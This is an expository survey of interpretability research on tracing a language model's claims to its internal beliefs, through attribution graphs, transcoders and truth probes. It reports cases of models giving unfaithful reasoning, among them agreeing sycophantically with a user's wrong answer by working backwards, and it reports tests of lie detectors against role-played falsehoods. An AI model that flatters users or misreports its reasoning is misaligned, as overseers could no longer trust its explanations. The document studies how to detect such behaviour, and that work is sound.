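Better training could reduce all of these problems, but it wouldn't answer the main objection to dictionaries, which is that there are far too many propositions to give each one a feature. With 200 countries and 150 currencies, there are 30,000 propositions of the form "this country uses this currency", and as many denials. Chalmers allows that some features may correspond to propositions, and the feature for programming errors is a good candidate. But he rules out a dictionary that covers every proposition.

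Chalmers replies that a dictionary may need only the concepts, if another method can show how the model has combined them. For example, a lookup would find the features for "France" and "the euro", and a test of binding would show whether the model has joined them. He says there is "a long way to go". The propositional probes that Feng and colleagues built worked only in a small closed world and couldn't identify roles. A combined method would also have to distinguish believing that France uses the euro from denying or supposing it. Features for these attitudes might exist, but it isn't clear that current dictionaries contain them.

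So far, dictionaries have mainly helped researchers find particular states, such as the features for unknown names or faulty code, which they then tested by intervention. None of these experiments started with an arbitrary sentence and recovered the belief it rested on. For the euro claim, a lookup might suggest that France and currencies are involved, which would give the researcher something to test.

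Another option is to drop the fixed dictionary. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) takes a concept written in words, derives a direction for it from the model's own activations, and scores it alongside other candidates. The list of candidates can change with each question, so it can include concepts too rare to have a feature in a precomputed dictionary. The method can rank only the candidates on its list, so it would miss a belief that nobody thought to include.

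## Tracing the claim back through the computation

When a model writes "euros", a dictionary lookup can list the active features, but many of them have little to do with that word. Attribution methods work backwards from the word, estimating how much each earlier state contributed to it. This should give a shorter list of candidate beliefs and some idea of how they relate to each other.

### Causal tracing

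Meng and colleagues used causal tracing, an early method of this kind, on GPT-2 XL. They added noise to a subject's name, then restored one internal state at a time. The results suggested that the middle-layer states at the last token of the name were important to the model's answer.

Meng and colleagues could edit facts by changing weights in that region, which seemed to confirm that the model stored the facts there. Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested this inference in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) and found almost no relationship between how strongly tracing pointed to a layer and how well they could edit the fact in that layer. Tracing shows where information passes during a run, which may not be the best place to change the stored belief.

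Causal tracing also doesn't show what the restored activation represents. For a prompt about the Space Needle, the activation might encode "Seattle", "tower" and "tourist attraction" at once.

### Building an attribution graph

An attribution graph divides the computation into features that people can label. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains how to build one for a single prompt and a single output token.

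The MLPs are the main obstacle, because each feature is spread over many neurons and each neuron applies its own nonlinear function. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda proposed replacing an MLP with a transcoder, a wider network with few active units that learns to produce the MLP's output from its input:

MLP(x) ≈ b + Σᵢ aᵢ dᵢ

Here b is a constant vector, and aᵢ is the activity of feature i, which depends on how well x matches the feature's encoder direction eᵢ. The feature writes along its decoder direction dᵢ. A sparse autoencoder only reconstructs an activation, while a transcoder approximates a step of the computation. Ameisen and colleagues use cross-layer transcoders, whose features each read the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Their largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features.

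Next, the researcher freezes attention and normalisation. They record how much each position attended to each earlier one on this prompt and how much the model rescaled the residual stream, then treat these values as constants. With these values fixed, doubling a feature's activity exactly doubles its direct effect on the input to any later feature.

The transcoder never reproduces the MLPs perfectly, so the researcher adds back the difference at each layer and token as a fixed vector called an error node. With these corrections, the replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original model on this prompt.

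The graph's nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error nodes and the output logits. The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t is

A(s → t) = aₛ · Σ_ℓ eₜ · (J_ℓ dₛ,ℓ).

The sum covers each layer ℓ that the source writes to before the target reads. The Jacobian J_ℓ maps a change in the residual stream at the source's position to the resulting change at the target's position, through the frozen attention and the residual stream.

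For example, suppose the residual stream has only two dimensions. The source feature responds to "Eiffel Tower" in the user's question, and the target feature represents France at the token "need". Let the source have activity 3 and write the vector (0.5, 0.2). A single attention head connects the two positions with an attention weight of 0.4, and its matrix doubles the second coordinate. The vector that arrives is

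0.4 · (0.5, 0.4) = (0.2, 0.16).

If the target's encoder direction is (2, 1), the edge is

3 · (2 · 0.2 + 1 · 0.16) = 1.68.

A feature's incoming edges add up to its total input. Suppose the France feature is active when its input is at least 1. An "Eiffel Tower" feature contributes 1.68, a "Paris" feature contributes 0.9, an error node contributes 0.3 and another feature contributes −0.4. The total is 2.48, so the France feature is active. Without the Eiffel Tower feature, the total would be 0.80 and the France feature would be inactive.

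A full graph can have millions of edges, so the researcher has to prune it. The usual method takes the absolute value of each edge and divides it by the total for its target. The Eiffel Tower feature then supplies 1.68 / 3.28, or 51%, of the input to France. If France supplies 60% of the input to the "euros" logit, the path through both edges has a strength of 0.51 · 0.60 ≈ 0.31. A node's influence is the sum over all its paths to the output. If M is the matrix of these shares, the influence of every node on every other is

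M + M² + M³ + … = (I − M)⁻¹ − I.

Ameisen and colleagues use hand-chosen thresholds to keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges responsible for about 98% of what remains. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (Harrasse, Draye and colleagues, 2026) uses 80% and 95%. Pruning typically removes about nine in ten nodes, but often leaves hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

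The researcher then groups features that play the same role on this prompt, such as several features for the word "digital" in different contexts. The resulting diagram is a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, the researcher suppresses or strengthens a group in that model and checks whether later features and the output change as the diagram predicts.

### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues used this method to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku responds to prompts, including the one about the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, while features for "capital" activate a group that promotes naming a capital. The Texas features and this group both activate another group that promotes "Austin". The shortcut is a direct edge from the Dallas features to the "Austin" group.

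When the experimenters suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened but the group for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened the group for naming a capital but not the Texas features. When they suppressed the group for naming a capital, the model completed the sentence with something that wasn't a capital.

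This, together with the swap from Texas to California that produced "Sacramento", is good evidence that the answer depended on a representation of Texas. But no node in the graph has the content "Dallas is in Texas". The closest thing to it is the edge from Dallas to Texas, which shows that the Dallas node activates the Texas node, but not that the model represents Dallas as being in Texas. The researcher still has to supply that proposition, as with a dictionary lookup.

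Grouping the features by hand takes an experienced reader about two hours per prompt, according to an estimate cited by Birardi and Paulo (2026) in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*. Their automatic method records where each feature is most active across a few related prompts. A feature that always peaks on "Texas" goes into a Texas group, while one that peaks on the word just before "Austin" goes into a group for saying "Austin". On the Dallas prompt in Gemma-2-2B, the method sorted 458 of 1,182 features into eight groups.

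To test the groups of features, the researchers suppressed those from one prompt, added those from another, and checked whether the model gave the second prompt's answer. For comparison, they did the same with random features from the same layers.

| Question | Swaps tried | Success with labeled groups | Success with random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
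| Author of the book with a character | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founder of the company that makes a product | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| First name of a painting's painter | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

In a smaller comparison that used Dallas as the target, the automatic groups for Dallas's graph worked for 40 of 49 other states, and the hand-made groups worked for 38. Attention could change during these swaps, which makes the test harder to pass. But Birardi and Paulo searched for a good strength and counted a swap as successful if any of seven combinations of groups worked. Some combinations included the features for the answer itself, and adding features for "Austin" can produce "Austin" regardless of what the model represents about Texas. The most useful test for matching therefore changes only the middle step, which here is the state.

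### Beliefs the text doesn't mention

A graph can also reveal a belief that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Lindsey and colleagues described a pregnant patient with high blood pressure, a headache and abdominal pain, and asked Claude 3.5 Haiku which other symptom to ask about. It chose visual disturbances. The graph contained features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that nobody had mentioned. The patient's symptoms activated these features, which in turn activated features for further signs of the condition.

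When the experimenters suppressed the preeclampsia features, the model instead suggested asking about decreased appetite, which fits the other diagnosis in the graph, a gallbladder or bile duct disorder. So the original recommendation seems to have depended on something like "she probably has preeclampsia". In another case, the model recommended asking about chest pain, but the graph didn't show whether the model was comparing how likely that symptom was under two diagnoses.

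Lindsey and colleagues also traced a false claim to its source. When they asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he didn't write. In this model, "can't answer" features are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. Karpathy's name activated the familiarity features, which seem to have suppressed the "can't answer" features even though the model lacked the answer. When the researchers inhibited the familiarity features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. Correcting the model's beliefs about that paper might therefore not fix the problem, because the model could still invent a different title.

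These examples are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried. Even in those cases, the graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

### When written reasoning differs from the computation

Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along parallel paths. One path estimates that the sum is around 92, another computes the final digit, 5, from 6 and 9, and together they produce 95. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by suppressing the features for a number ending in 6. The model then answered 98, which has the right tens digit but the wrong last digit.

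When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had done a sum like this, it described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. The graph showed no such procedure. The model had probably learned to explain addition from people's written explanations, and learned to do addition separately. Its claim "I carried the 1" is false, but it needn't be a lie, because nothing suggests that the model represents how it actually adds.

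In another example from Lindsey and colleagues, a user asked for 5 · cos(23423), rounded down, and mentioned having got 4 by hand. The model wrote that the cosine was about 0.8, multiplied by 5 and agreed with the user. The cosine is about 0.755, so the correct answer is 3. The graph showed that the model had worked backwards from the user's answer to find a cosine that would give 4. Anyone reading the written steps would wrongly conclude that the 4 depended on the 0.8.

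Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, tried to detect unfaithful reasoning automatically. They used reasoning that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had written and people had labeled as faithful or unfaithful. In each sentence, their method selects a few tokens where the model was uncertain and a different token would have changed what followed. It then traces a small graph back from the last of these tokens.

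A neural network condenses each sentence's graph into a vector, and the method links these vectors into a structure for the whole chain of reasoning. To represent the written reasoning, the method builds a matching structure from the model's average activations over each sentence. Training makes the distance between the two structures small for faithful examples and large for unfaithful ones. The table compares the method's accuracy with that of a language model that judged the reasoning from its text.

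| Questions | Graph-based detector | Language model as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 69.0% | 52.9% |
| Common misconceptions | 78.0% | 61.1% |
| Mathematics | 77.0% | 73.7% |
| Biology | 78.0% | 70.2% |

The improvement suggests that the graphs contain useful information, although the gain in mathematics is small. But the labels come from people who looked for signs of unfaithfulness in the text, such as reasoning that seems to justify an answer already chosen. A detector trained on these labels learns to predict those people's judgements, which could be wrong about the computation. It also scores the chain of reasoning as a whole, so it doesn't identify the belief that the answer depended on.

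### A claim is longer than a token

A standard attribution graph explains one token. For "You will need euros to visit the Eiffel Tower", the obvious token to explain is "euros", and subtracting the logit for "pounds" focuses the graph on the choice of currency. Many claims have no single obvious token to explain. The claim "this program is safe to run" could depend on "safe", on the absence of "not", or on the model not mentioning a flaw three lines earlier. A graph of the token "safe" may mostly explain why an adjective fits there.

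The graph for one word also doesn't explain why the model wrote the words before it. If the model writes "France uses the euro" and then "so you will need euros", the graph for the last word leads back to "euro" in the first sentence and stops there, because that word is now part of the input. Explaining why the model wrote "euro" takes another graph, so tracing a conclusion through a page of reasoning means joining many graphs.

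One alternative is to explain the probability of the whole sentence. Its logarithm is the sum of the log probabilities of the tokens, so a researcher can add up each feature's effects across tokens. But this favours features that affect many tokens slightly. Suppose a belief about France makes "euros" nine times as likely and affects nothing else. It adds ln 9, or about 2.2, to the total. If a feature for brisk travel advice adds only 0.3 for each of ten tokens, it contributes 3.0 and ranks above the belief.

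Comparing two sentences in the same style can cancel most of that effect. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, do this at OpenAI with whole answers. They compute a score for each feature i at each token t of the prompt:

δᵢ,ₜ = −(gₜ · dᵢ) ((aₜ − ā) · dᵢ)

Here aₜ is a middle-layer activation, ā is its average over many prompts and dᵢ is the feature's direction. The gradient gₜ gives the rate at which the loss, minus the log-probability of the answer, changes with the activation. Suppose that moving one unit along dᵢ lowers the loss by 0.2, and that the activation is 5 units above average in that direction. The score is then 1, which means that resetting the activation to its average along dᵢ would raise the loss by about 1 and reduce the probability of the answer to roughly 37% of its original value. The score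 is an estimate from the slope at one point, so it can be poor if the slope changes along the way. It takes little enough computation to apply to a dictionary of 2 million features.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing first studied a model that had become broadly misaligned after training on inaccurate health information. They collected 35 pairs of answers, each with one misaligned and one acceptable answer to the same prompt, and ranked features by the difference in their scores. They then steered models with each of the top 100 features and had GPT-5 grade the new answers. More features in this set changed the behaviour than in a set of the 100 features whose activity differed most between the misaligned model and a normal one. The same was true in a second study, which used 148 pairs and a model that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't.

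The top feature was the same in both studies. It was most active on heated political writing, and steering with it increased misaligned answers by 53% and inappropriate endorsements by 40%. Dupre la Tour and Mossing call it the "provocative" feature. It looks more like a tone than a belief, so a method that always gave a belief as the explanation would have been wrong here.

Pairs of answers are harder to use for a single factual claim. Dupre la Tour and Mossing recommend using answers the model has produced, since the aim is to find what caused them. If a model always writes "euros", the researcher has no natural "pounds" answer to compare. Natural pairs also tend to differ in many claims at once. The scores cover only the prompt, so they miss anything the model works out while writing.

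Another approach traces a belief instead of the words. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* that a model can represent something without expressing it in the next token. For example, a model may recognise an abusive quotation in a report and continue with the harmless word "removed". A graph of the computation that produced "removed" may not explain how the model recognised the abuse.

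Their method builds the same kind of graph but replaces the logit with the score of a probe, S = θ · x, where θ is the probe's direction and x is the residual stream. The graph then shows why the concept is readable on a given prompt. For each prompt, they built one graph for the probe and one for the next token, then kept only the features that appeared in both.

| Model and concept | Original probe score | Score without probe-only features | Next token changed | Score without token-only features | Next token changed |
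|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, toxicity | 102.5 | 41.3 | 0% | 101.8 | 100% |
| Gemma-2-2B, truthfulness | 41.9 | 29.8 | 25% | 41.8 | 100% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, toxicity | 0.43 | −0.10 | 0% | 0.43 | 100% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, truthfulness | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0% | 0.09 | 100% |

Palit and colleagues conclude that knowing and saying rely on separate circuits. The results for toxicity fit this, but those for truthfulness are much weaker, and in Llama removing the probe-only features did not change the score. The separation is also partly built into the test, because each set contains only features that mattered to one target and not the other. In addition, a model can continue a false statement without using the signal that it is false. The next token might depend much more on that signal if someone asked whether the statement was true.

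The most interesting features for matching are those that appear in both graphs. In Gemma, removing these shared features reduced the truthfulness score from 41.9 to 2.9 and changed the next token in 67% of cases. The shared features could be where a belief influences what the model writes, or they could just help the model process the sentence. Some of the features behind the truthfulness score clearly aren't beliefs about truth. One responds to place names, which helps separate true statements from false ones in a dataset full of statements about cities.

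A graph traced back from a probe can show how the model came to represent a proposition, and one traced back from a token can show what produced a word. To match a statement to a belief, we also need to trace the path from the proposition to the whole claim. None of these experiments did that for an open-ended statement.

### Why the model looked where it did

Freezing attention makes the graph's edges easy to calculate, but the graph can't explain why the model attended to one word and not another. Ameisen and colleagues give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". The graph correctly traces this word to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show how the model found it.

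The problem is worse for multiple-choice questions. When the model answers "B" to a question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph leads back to the letter B in the list of options. The belief that the war ended in 1945 affects the answer by directing attention to option B, so the belief can be missing from the graph altogether.

Binding is likely to cause a similar problem. Suppose a user is visiting the Eiffel Tower while her brother visits Tokyo Tower, and she asks which currency she needs. The graph might trace "euros" back to the Eiffel Tower and France without showing why the model used her destination instead of her brother's.

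Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, address this by explaining the attention scores too. Before the softmax, a head's score for attending from one position to another is q · Wk, where q and k are the residual streams at the two positions and W is a matrix set by the head's weights. If each stream is a sum of features, with activities aᵢ and bⱼ and directions uᵢ and vⱼ, then

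score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ (uᵢ · W vⱼ) + terms for biases and errors.

Each term shows how much one pair of features raises or lowers an attention score. Kamath and colleagues also divide each edge of the graph among the attention heads that carry it, to show which scores need explaining.

In the multiple-choice example, the important heads responded to features marking an option as the correct answer. The experimenters weakened these features on option B and added them to option A or C, which moved the model's answer to the new option. In the Sally example, the heads responded to features for names in general and for the names of aunts and uncles in particular. Suppressing the aunt-and-uncle features made the model predict common names for aunts instead.

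This recovers much of what the original graphs leave out, but the scores only show what draws attention to a position. Positions compete for attention, so the researcher still has to find by hand what kept it away from the others. The new graphs also use sparse autoencoders between layers instead of transcoders, so the edges through the MLPs are no longer exactly linear. In later work, *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) divides attention scores among features, including binding features, and measures how much of each score remains unexplained. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) instead retrains GPT-2 so that its attention is sparse, then builds attribution graphs for the result.

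### Missing causes and missing steps

Error nodes affect later features, but nothing in the graph explains the error nodes themselves. When Ameisen and colleagues used scrambled letters to ask Claude 3.5 Haiku for malware, the model refused. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so they couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal. Explanations may be most valuable for unusual text like this. Larger transcoders reduce the errors, but they have the same defects as other learned dictionaries.

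A graph normally shows only active features, so it would also leave out the "can't answer" features, whose suppression allowed the false claim about Karpathy. Lindsey and colleagues found this mechanism by comparing a famous name with an invented one, so they already had an idea of what to look for.

Even a complete graph would describe the replacement model, not the original. Without error nodes or frozen attention, the best replacement for a small 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on only about half of a set of fairly difficult prompts. Adding the errors back makes the two models' outputs identical on the prompt being studied, but they could still reach that output through different computations.

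The best way to check a graph is to intervene on the original model. Across 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues removed each feature in the graph in turn and measured the effect on the other features. The influence the graph predicted between pairs of features had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect, so individual edges are a fairly good guide over short distances. But when they disturbed the original and replacement models in the same way, the effects were similar one layer later and grew increasingly different over the next several layers. Some successful tests are also weak evidence, because when attention is frozen, the method almost guarantees that a feature will have the predicted direct effect on the next one. Effects further along, especially on the output, are better evidence.

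*Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an error that matters particularly for matching statements to beliefs. The experimenters built a two-layer network by hand to compute (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). The first layer computes the two XORs, and the second combines the results. A cross-layer transcoder trained on all 16 possible inputs reproduced the outputs perfectly but had no active features in the second layer. Its first-layer features formed a lookup table mapping the inputs directly to the final answer, so its graph omitted the step that the network used.

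The training penalty encourages one early feature to replace several later ones. A cross-layer feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers has a combined decoder length of √4 = 2, while four separate features that each write one such vector have a total length of 4. The penalty depends on this length, so once an early feature is active, having it also write to later layers adds less to the penalty than activating separate features there.

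Real language models show signs of the same shortcut. In Gemma-2-2B, nearly all of the cross-layer transcoder's contribution to the output came from the first two layers, while ordinary transcoders' contributions were spread evenly over the layers. One commenter replied that such a shortcut matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs, and suggested testing the toy transcoder on some. The experimenters answered that two different methods of multiplication can agree on every input. To match claims to beliefs, we want to know which method the model uses.

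Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that cross-layer transcoders can change the structure of the computation. Their approach also works with ordinary transcoders, one for each layer, but the graphs are then harder to read. On one prompt about capitals, ordinary transcoders produced a chain of seven steps, all Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version reduced to features in a single layer. Ordinary transcoders can also be unfaithful to the computation. Neuronpedia, an online platform for exploring these graphs, hosts replications and extensions of the method by researchers from five organisations.

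This bias towards shortcuts makes a missing step weaker evidence than a visible one. If a graph for the euro claim runs straight from the Eiffel Tower to "euros", the model may have used a direct association, or the transcoder may have left out the model's belief about France. If France does appear in the graph, and replacing it with Japan in the original model changes "euros" to "yen", the claim very probably depended on what the model represented about the country.

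## Testing the claim against its negation

Unlike an attribution graph, which starts from the words a model has written, contrast-pair probing starts from a proposition and tests whether the model represents it as true. A researcher writes down the claim and its negation, runs both through the model, and compares the activations along a truth direction, a direction in activation space that separates true sentences from false ones.

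### Scoring one pair

For the euro claim, the pair could be "Visitors to the Eiffel Tower need euros" and "Visitors to the Eiffel Tower do not need euros". The researcher records the activation h at the last token of each sentence, and a probe turns each activation into a probability that the sentence is true:

p = σ(θ · h + b)

Here θ is the truth direction, b is a learned number, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Call the probability p⁺ for the claim and p⁻ for its negation. If the probe works, the two should add up to about 1, so p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ are two estimates of the same thing, and the researcher averages them:

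score = ½ (p⁺ + 1 − p⁻)

If p⁺ is 0.9 and p⁻ is 0.2, the score is 0.85, and the model apparently believes the claim. Because the claim and its negation are nearly identical sentences, anything the probe picks up from their shared topic shifts both probabilities in the same direction and largely cancels out in the score.

The truth direction can come from labeled examples. The simplest supervised probe takes the average activation on true sentences and subtracts the average on false ones. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, found a direction without any labels, using a method they called contrast-consistent search (CCS). They answered each of many yes-or-no questions both ways to make contrast pairs. From every "yes" activation they subtracted the average "yes" activation, and likewise for "no", so that the probe couldn't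 simply detect which word came last. Then they chose θ and b to minimise the average, over all pairs, of

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve this by always outputting 0.5, so the second term penalises low confidence.

| p⁺ | p⁻ | First term | Second term | Loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
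| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 | 0.50 |

The top two rows have the same loss and opposite verdicts, so the loss doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true". Burns and colleagues used whichever reading was more accurate, so a CCS probe's accuracy can't fall below 50%. The probe's outputs also can't be read as degrees of belief, because a probe that outputs 0.6 and 0.4 for a claim and its negation can always reduce its loss by moving to 0.99 and 0.01, however unsure the model is.

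Across five models and ten datasets, CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly. Asking the models directly gave 67.2%, after a correction for their bias towards particular answers, and a supervised probe reached 83.7%. The most promising result was with UnifiedQA. When the prompt began with wrongly answered questions, the model's own accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the accuracy of CCS rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. CCS was just 61.7% accurate on GPT-J, the only model tested with the same basic design as today's chatbots.

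Supervised probes are more accurate, but they need sentences that people can label, and often nobody can label the claims most worth checking. The labels also record what people believe rather than what the model believes. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) gives the example "The city of Bissau is in Congo". People can check a map and label this false, but a model that never learned about Bissau has no belief about its location for the probe to find.

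### Other features that fit the loss

CCS rests on the idea that few things in a model besides truth behave consistently under negation. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss can't tell truth from any other yes-or-no property of a question. Let h be 1 if the question mentions a European country and 0 if it doesn't. A probe that outputs p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h has a loss of

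(h − h)² + min(h, 1 − h)² = 0,

which is the lowest possible. It would label every claim about France true and every claim about Japan false.

The proof shows only that such a probe exists, not that training would find it. So Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments, mostly on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. In the first, each contrast pair had one prompt that labelled a film review positive and one that labelled it negative. They added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. The CCS probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, and many of the probes detected the added word perfectly.

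In a more realistic version, the prompt described a character called Alice as an expert on reviews and stated her opinion, which the experimenters had chosen at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. They may not have found a representation of her belief, because, as Farquhar and colleagues point out, a probe could get the same result by checking whether the two occurrences of "positive" or "negative" in the text matched.

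That explanation doesn't account for their third experiment, in which Alice never gives an opinion on the text in question. The prompt shows her sorting texts by topic and deliberately answering wrongly about companies because she dislikes capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave the answer Alice would have given, although they differed from the rest only in their random starting values. Two other unsupervised methods mostly gave the right answer.

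A researcher who trained CCS on conversations full of other people's opinions could likewise end up reporting a user's belief as the model's.

Part of the problem is that CCS seems to make little use of consistency. Its predictions largely agree with those of principal component analysis, which ignores negation and finds the direction along which the pairs differ most. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) states the underlying assumption that subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference within each pair, and that the next most prominent difference is knowledge.

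More consistency rules might exclude "Banana", but Farquhar and colleagues doubt that they would exclude Alice, because a simulated character's beliefs can be consistent too. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) make the point more generally in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. The probability that a sentence is true and commonly believed and the probability that it is false or not commonly believed add up to 1. A probe for "true and commonly believed" is therefore just as coherent as a probe for truth. Supervised probes have the same weakness.

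### Negation

A test built on negation needs a probe that can handle the word "not". The supervised probes that Levinstein and Herrmann trained on the late layers of LLaMA 30B classified only 53% to 60% of negated facts correctly, even though their training data included the unnegated versions of the same facts and some negated statements about companies.

Their CCS probes did no better. They reached a very low loss, usually by detecting the negation, but their accuracy was only 50% to 57%. At the last layer, the average output was 0.968 for sentences without "not" and 0.035 for sentences with it, although only about half of each were true. Subtracting each group's average activation was meant to prevent this, but these probes were small nonlinear networks, which can separate two groups of activations even when the groups have the same average.

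Later work suggests that a probe's accuracy on negated sentences depends strongly on the layer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. From layer 4 to layer 10, the probes classified such sentences almost perfectly but gave the wrong answer on almost all negated ones. By the middle layers, they worked on both.

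A backwards probe of this kind is useless for contrast pairs. If the claim is true, p⁺ is high. The negation is false, but the probe's output is reversed on negated sentences, so p⁻ is high too. The score is then 0.5, as in the last row of the table. The pair does reveal the fault, because the two probabilities add up to 1.8 instead of 1.

The choice of layer can't fully explain the failure, since Levinstein and Herrmann used late layers. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) hypothesizes that the failure comes more from the language model than from the probe. If so, probes could work better on newer models for simple facts. But Poulis and colleagues found that truth directions become unreliable when judging a statement requires intermediate results, such as a count of the cities on a list that are in Germany. Many claims in open-ended text are more like the counting task than like "Paris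 is in France".

### Other topics and longer conversations

A researcher who wants to check arbitrary claims needs one truth direction that works for all of them. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes trained on Llama-3.3-70B with any one of five types of truth worked on the others, but failed to detect sycophantic lies and lies told when the situation calls for a falsehood. A probe trained on all the types together worked on all of them, so a general direction exists, but finding it required examples of each kind of lie.

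*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports more pessimistic results, with probes trained on different tasks mostly pointing in different directions and failing to transfer. The title somewhat overstates the geometry, because the paper counts a cosine similarity below 0.5 as nearly orthogonal, and 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees. For checking claims, the failures to transfer matter more than the exact angles.

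The probes' accuracy also depends on the position of the claim. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, trained probes on single statements and tested them on conversations with two 8-billion-parameter models. The probes worked quite well when a short conversation ended with the falsehood, but very poorly when unrelated small talk followed it. Adding a closing request to consider truth and lies in the conversation restored much of the accuracy. A request to count letters also helped, though less, so part of the improvement came from ending every text in the same way.

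This problem would affect the answer about the Eiffel Tower, where the euro claim comes first and details about opening hours and queues follow. A probe at the end of the answer might miss the claim. The researcher could instead probe at the end of the claim, or copy the claim into a separate text, which would remove the context.

Ichmoukhamedov and Martens centred the activations separately for each topic and format, using many conversations at once. Someone checking a single live claim doesn't have those conversations, so they would have to work out beforehand how to centre the activations.

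### True, false and neither

CCS also makes no allowance for a model that supports neither a claim nor its negation. In that case, an accurate probe would output something like p⁺ = p⁻ = 0.1, which the loss penalises heavily. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad argue for three verdicts instead. A statement counts as true if the model's knowledge supports it strongly enough, false if that knowledge supports its negation strongly enough, and neither otherwise.

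Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested probes on 16 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using true statements, false statements, and statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". Probes trained only on true and false statements often confidently classified the statements about invented things as true or false. The researchers therefore trained three probes, one for each kind of statement, that examine every token instead of just the last, and combined them. The combined probe was more accurate and worked better on new subjects. The directions for true and false were not opposites, so a low score for truth isn't the same as a high score for falsehood.

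Invented names may make the third verdict, "neither", look easier to detect than it is, because models have features that respond to unfamiliar names and a probe could rely on those. This experiment doesn't show that the probe would also detect the different state of a model that knows all about France but has no view on whether the queues are shorter in the evening.

### Whose belief the probe follows

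A model told to play a flat-earther will write that the Earth is flat. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested whether probes flag such statements as false or treat them as true. They collected 8,916 responses from three models playing 15 characters who deny established facts, including a medieval physician and a Party member from Orwell's *1984*. They judged the statements against the model's default belief, meaning the answer it consistently gives as an ordinary assistant.

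They first compared each character's false answers with the assistant's true ones. But the two sets of answers followed different system prompts (the instructions at the start of a conversation), so a probe could do well by recognising the prompt. They then placed both answers after the character's prompt.

Three further tests separate truth from something that usually goes with it. In the first, examples in the prompt rewarded wrong answers, which made a wrong answer more likely than the right one. In the second, the model played a character who privately believes something false, such as 7 × 6 = 13. In the third, the model was told to give 7 + 6 in square brackets and had to choose between "(13)" and "[11]", so only the wrong answer followed the instruction. The table gives the AUROC for Llama 3.3 70B, where 0.5 is chance and values near 0 mean the probe ranks answers backwards.

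| What the probe learned from | Separate prompts | Same role prompt | Truth against likelihood | Truth against role's belief | Truth against instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain true and false statements | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same statements as chat replies | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
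| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
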